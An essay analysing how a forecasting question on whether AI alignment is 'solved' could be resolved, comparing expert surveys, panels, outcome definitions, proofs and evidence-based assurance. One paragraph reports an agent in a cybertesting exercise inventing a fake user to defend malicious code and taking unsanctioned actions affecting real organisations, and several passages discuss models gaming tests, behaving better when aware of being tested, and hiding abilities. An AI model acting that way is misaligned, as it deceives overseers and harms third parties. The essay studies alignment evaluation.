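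Ordinary forecasting questions are much easier to settle. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had an expert resolve 100 machine-written questions, mostly on current affairs. This took 13 minutes per question on average. Only three questions had no valid answer, each because a data source was unavailable. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions.

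Nobody has a data source for judging whether alignment is "solved". In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether more capable AI would work against human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training taught the models to game the tests. A score also describes only the system tested, while a solution has to work on systems that nobody has built yet. For example, a method that relies on people checking an AI's work may fail once they can no longer follow that work.

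Failures can also stay hidden. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, an agent tasked with retrieving protected data from a simulated network invented a second user to defend its malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. If it was awareness, the improvement might disappear in ordinary use.

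### Agreement among experts

A judge could count expert opinions instead of testing machines. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defined such a measure for a forecasting competition held by the research organisation Ought. Shah imagined talking every year to the 1,000 best-paid AI researchers in industry and the 1,000 most cited in academia, then answering three questions about each person:

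1. Is the person's work related to AGI?
2. Does the person broadly understand the safety community's main concerns?
3. Does the person think that at least one of these concerns is still unsolved and that nobody should build superintelligent AGI until someone solves it?

The measure is the number of people with three Yes answers divided by the number whose work relates to AGI. Shah asked when it would reach one half. The reasoning was that companies and governments will accept the drawbacks of safer methods only if prestigious researchers believe the danger is real.

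Shah was measuring concern, so a judge of "solved" would have to look for a low share of concerned researchers. But the share can be low because researchers think the problem is solved or because they have never understood it. Shah's final forecast gave only a 3% chance that the share had already reached one half in 2020, so a judge looking for a minority would probably have declared the problem solved that year. The question's last possible answer, "after 2100", is also ambiguous. It covers both a superintelligence that kills everyone before half the researchers share the concern and one so benevolent that they see there was never anything to worry about.

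Counting only researchers who understand the concerns would fix part of this and change the result a lot. One participant misread the formula as doing so and guessed that seven of nine leading researchers would see an unsolved problem. After correcting the mistake and making other adjustments, the participant lowered the estimate to between a quarter and a third.

Even the corrected measure records what people believe, and beliefs can change for poor reasons. Another participant pointed to offices closing suddenly early in the Covid pandemic because fear spread from person to person, though the evidence had been available for some time. Shah agreed that opinion on AI safety could spread similarly.

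Experts disagree about whether even existing models are aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* takes the opposite view of current models. Its author often gives them very hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and acknowledges that this probably makes misalignment more common and more visible. Experts can therefore disagree because they use the same models for different work.

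Peter McCluskey's Manifold market, *Will AGI create a consensus among experts*, has a stricter criterion. The question is whether at least 90% of leading AI developers have agreed on a clear plan for keeping further development safe. The plan counts as safe if two thirds of well-informed people think its benefits substantially outweigh its risks and see little to gain from delaying for more safety research. It must also be about as specific as the Manhattan Project was a year before Hiroshima, or the Apollo programme two years before the Moon landing. In October 2025 the market stood at 35%, apparently with only ten traders.

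These criteria are unusually concrete, but they can be met by a plan that hasn't been shown to work. A year before Hiroshima, the Manhattan Project had not yet tested a bomb. McCluskey also intends to base the decision mainly on the answers of three leading AIs, with expert discussions and falling forecasts of catastrophe as a check. Relying on those answers would be a problem if the reliability of such systems were in dispute. The market settles a year after Metaculus resolves its question on general AI, so its answer will come too late for the control question.

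### A panel that rules by judgement

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list that Nuño Sempere and colleagues wrote for the funder Open Philanthropy, suggests a "resolution council" for questions that have no other source of an answer. The council would study the evidence and give its best estimate. Metaculus's own Resolution Councils have a narrower task, because their members must choose the answer that best fits the written criteria. Metaculus can also replace a member who becomes unavailable, so on a question that stays open for years, the people who decide may not be the ones forecasters had in mind.

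A council is useful when the facts exist but are scattered. One question on the list is how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The government will probably not publish a figure, and state spending is hard to separate from private spending, but a diligent council could make a reasonable estimate.

Another question on the list, marked as possibly unresolvable, is how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover comes from the first training run 10 to 100,000 times the size of GPT-4's. The authors note that a council could rule on it, but that this would partly defeat the purpose because its members would not necessarily know more than the forecasters. Whether a control method will work on future systems is the same kind of question, so forecasters would mostly be predicting the panel's opinions.

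Those opinions would depend heavily on who sat on the panel. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observes that people's view of Anthropic depends on how hard they think the problem is. Someone who thinks safety mainly takes care and excellent operations will see faults the company can fix, while someone who thinks it takes much more than that will find the outlook grim for every developer. Two such people on a panel could read the same evidence and vote differently.

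Cotra advises outside evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own views and see which evaluators are competent. A panel that did this would find it harder to hide careless reasoning or undue friendliness to a company, but it would still have to decide how far results from today's models apply to future ones.

### Judging by outcomes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines success by what actually happens. In the opening essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith considers the problem solved if people have

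- avoided a loss of control, in which AIs acting against their users' and designers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet,
- gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence, whether or not they choose to use them,
- built superintelligent AI agents, and
- become able to draw on those agents' main beneficial abilities safely.

Carlsmith expects a typical loss of control to involve violence, coercion or blatant manipulation, so most failures would be easy to recognise. Success is harder to confirm, because checking that an agent is safely providing its main abilities requires knowing what it can do when it tries its best, and an agent with other goals might hide that.

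Under this definition, the control question cannot resolve Yes. The definition requires superintelligent agents, which could almost certainly pass the tests for weak AGI, so weak AGI would exist by the time the problem could count as solved. A judge could wait for the outcome, but the control question would already have resolved No.

A looser requirement is hard to judge for a different reason. Humans have not lost control so far, but Carlsmith calls this "avoiding" the problem, because nobody has built superintelligent agents. Carlsmith uses "handling" the problem for cases where people build such agents and stay safe, but can use them only for certain tasks or under severe restrictions. The control question allows for confinement as well as good goals, so its judge would have to decide whether handling the problem is enough.

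Carlsmith's definition also allows for a later disaster, since one developer might solve the problem too late to stop a reckless competitor. Carlsmith leaves out stricter standards, such as permanent safety or methods that work at every level of intelligence, because a safe superintelligence could help people meet them. The definition makes sense as a research goal, but a reader who saw "solved" on Metaculus would probably expect more.

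### Proof and demonstrated assurance

The strictest standard for "solved" would require proof. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roman Yampolskiy points out that nobody has formally established that AGI or superintelligence can be controlled, and he draws on several fields to argue that full control of advanced AI is impossible. If he is right and "solved" means full control, the answer to the control question is No regardless of what researchers achieve. Even the 1% forecast would then be too high, and changes in it would not measure progress.

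Yampolskiy cites Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which implies that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The same is true of whether a program will ever do something harmful. Suppose a checker could tell this for every program. Adding a harmful act as the last step of a harmless program would create a new program that does harm exactly if the original one stops. The checker would therefore also solve the stopping problem, which is impossible.

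This rules out a checker that works on every program, but a developer needs assurance about only one system and can design it to be easier to check. Solving alignment also need not mean proving that a system is aligned. Carlsmith's definition, for instance, does not demand perfect motives. Regulators certify aircraft on evidence of very low failure rates, without proof that none will crash. Similar evidence may be less reliable for an AI system, which could behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

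Test results alone give a weak guarantee. If a system passes *n* independent tests with no failures, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, and a system that performs a million tasks a day would then fail about a thousand times a day. The limit also applies only if the tests resemble real use.

Developers therefore combine tests with other arguments. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, an analysis of the training the models received, and an alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

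The four arguments are stronger together, provided they do not all fail for the same reason. If a badly misaligned model had an independent 30% chance of getting past each one, it would get past all four less than 1% of the time. If a single weakness defeated all four, that chance would be 30%. Models' ability to recognise tests could be such a weakness, at least for the arguments that rely on observed behaviour. Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models' abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

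METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

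That reason matters a great deal for judging whether alignment is "solved", because safety that comes from limited ability will not last as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. If specialists with access to a company's internal report cannot confidently rule out misalignment in existing models, a judge is unlikely to be able to do so for future ones.

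### Whether the order is reasonable

Another objection is that researchers may not be able to solve alignment, or confirm that they have, until AGI exists. They learn about alignment largely by experimenting on AI systems, finding failures and trying again. Some problems may not appear until systems are very capable, and nobody can confirm a fix for a problem that has not appeared. The tools for checking a solution may also arrive late. A reliable test for hidden goals would probably require a way to read those goals inside the model, and researchers who could do that would already be much closer to a solution.

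On this view, a low forecast is weak evidence about whether researchers will eventually succeed, because the decisive experiments may simply come after the deadline. Carlsmith places a lot of hope in AIs that fall short of full superintelligence but are capable enough to radically improve safety research.

The objection is weaker for weak AGI than for superintelligence. Current models can already do most of what the weak AGI tests require, so researchers can experiment on systems close to weak AGI before it arrives. There is also good reason to want some assurance in advance, because trial and error works only if people survive the errors and can correct them. They might not get a second attempt with a system powerful enough to take control.

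Metaculus's question on whether "AI philosophical competence" will be solved avoids this difficulty because its deadline is five years after AGI. Philosophical competence roughly means the ability to reason well about matters, such as ethics, that no experiment can settle, so success is even harder to verify than safe behaviour. Yet the forecast in November 2025 was 11%, far above the control question's 1%. The later deadline is a plausible reason, since AGI could work on the problem during those years, but the questions also cover different problems and may have attracted different people.

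Such questions are hard to schedule. will_aldred opened this one in July 2024 and it is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2036. When the forecast stood at 11%, the median forecast date for general AI was June 2033. If that general AI counts as AGI for this question, the five years would end in 2038, more than two years after the scheduled resolution.

### One case under four definitions

Suppose that in March 2027, before weak AGI exists, a laboratory publishes a new training method. All current models trained with it pass every available alignment test, including some the laboratory had never seen. Of the experts who understand the safety concerns, 80% accept the method as a solution and 20% expect it to fail on more capable systems. The leading developers are split in the same proportions.

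The table shows how a judge would rule at that point. Each panel has five members, drawn at random from the experts, who vote according to their own views.

| Rule for "solved" | What the judge finds | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half of informed experts see an unsolved concern | 20% do | Yes |
| At least 90% of leading developers agree | 80% do | No |
| A majority of the panel agrees | Depends on who is drawn | 94% chance of Yes |
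| The whole panel agrees | Depends on who is drawn | 33% chance of Yes |
| Carlsmith's outcomes | No superintelligent agents exist | No |
| Proof of full control | No proof exists | No |
| Good evidence for current models | The models pass every test | Yes |
| Good evidence for future systems | Nobody can test them yet | No |

The choice of panel matters as much as the voting rule. If the organisers drew the five members from a group in which only 40% accepted the method, the chance of a majority for Yes would fall from 94% to 32% on the same evidence.

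Suppose a forecaster gives this case a 10% chance of occurring before weak AGI and sees no other way for the question to resolve Yes. That person should enter 10% if the rule is a simple majority of informed experts, about 3% if it is a unanimous panel, and 0.1%, the lowest forecast Metaculus allows, if it is Carlsmith's definition.
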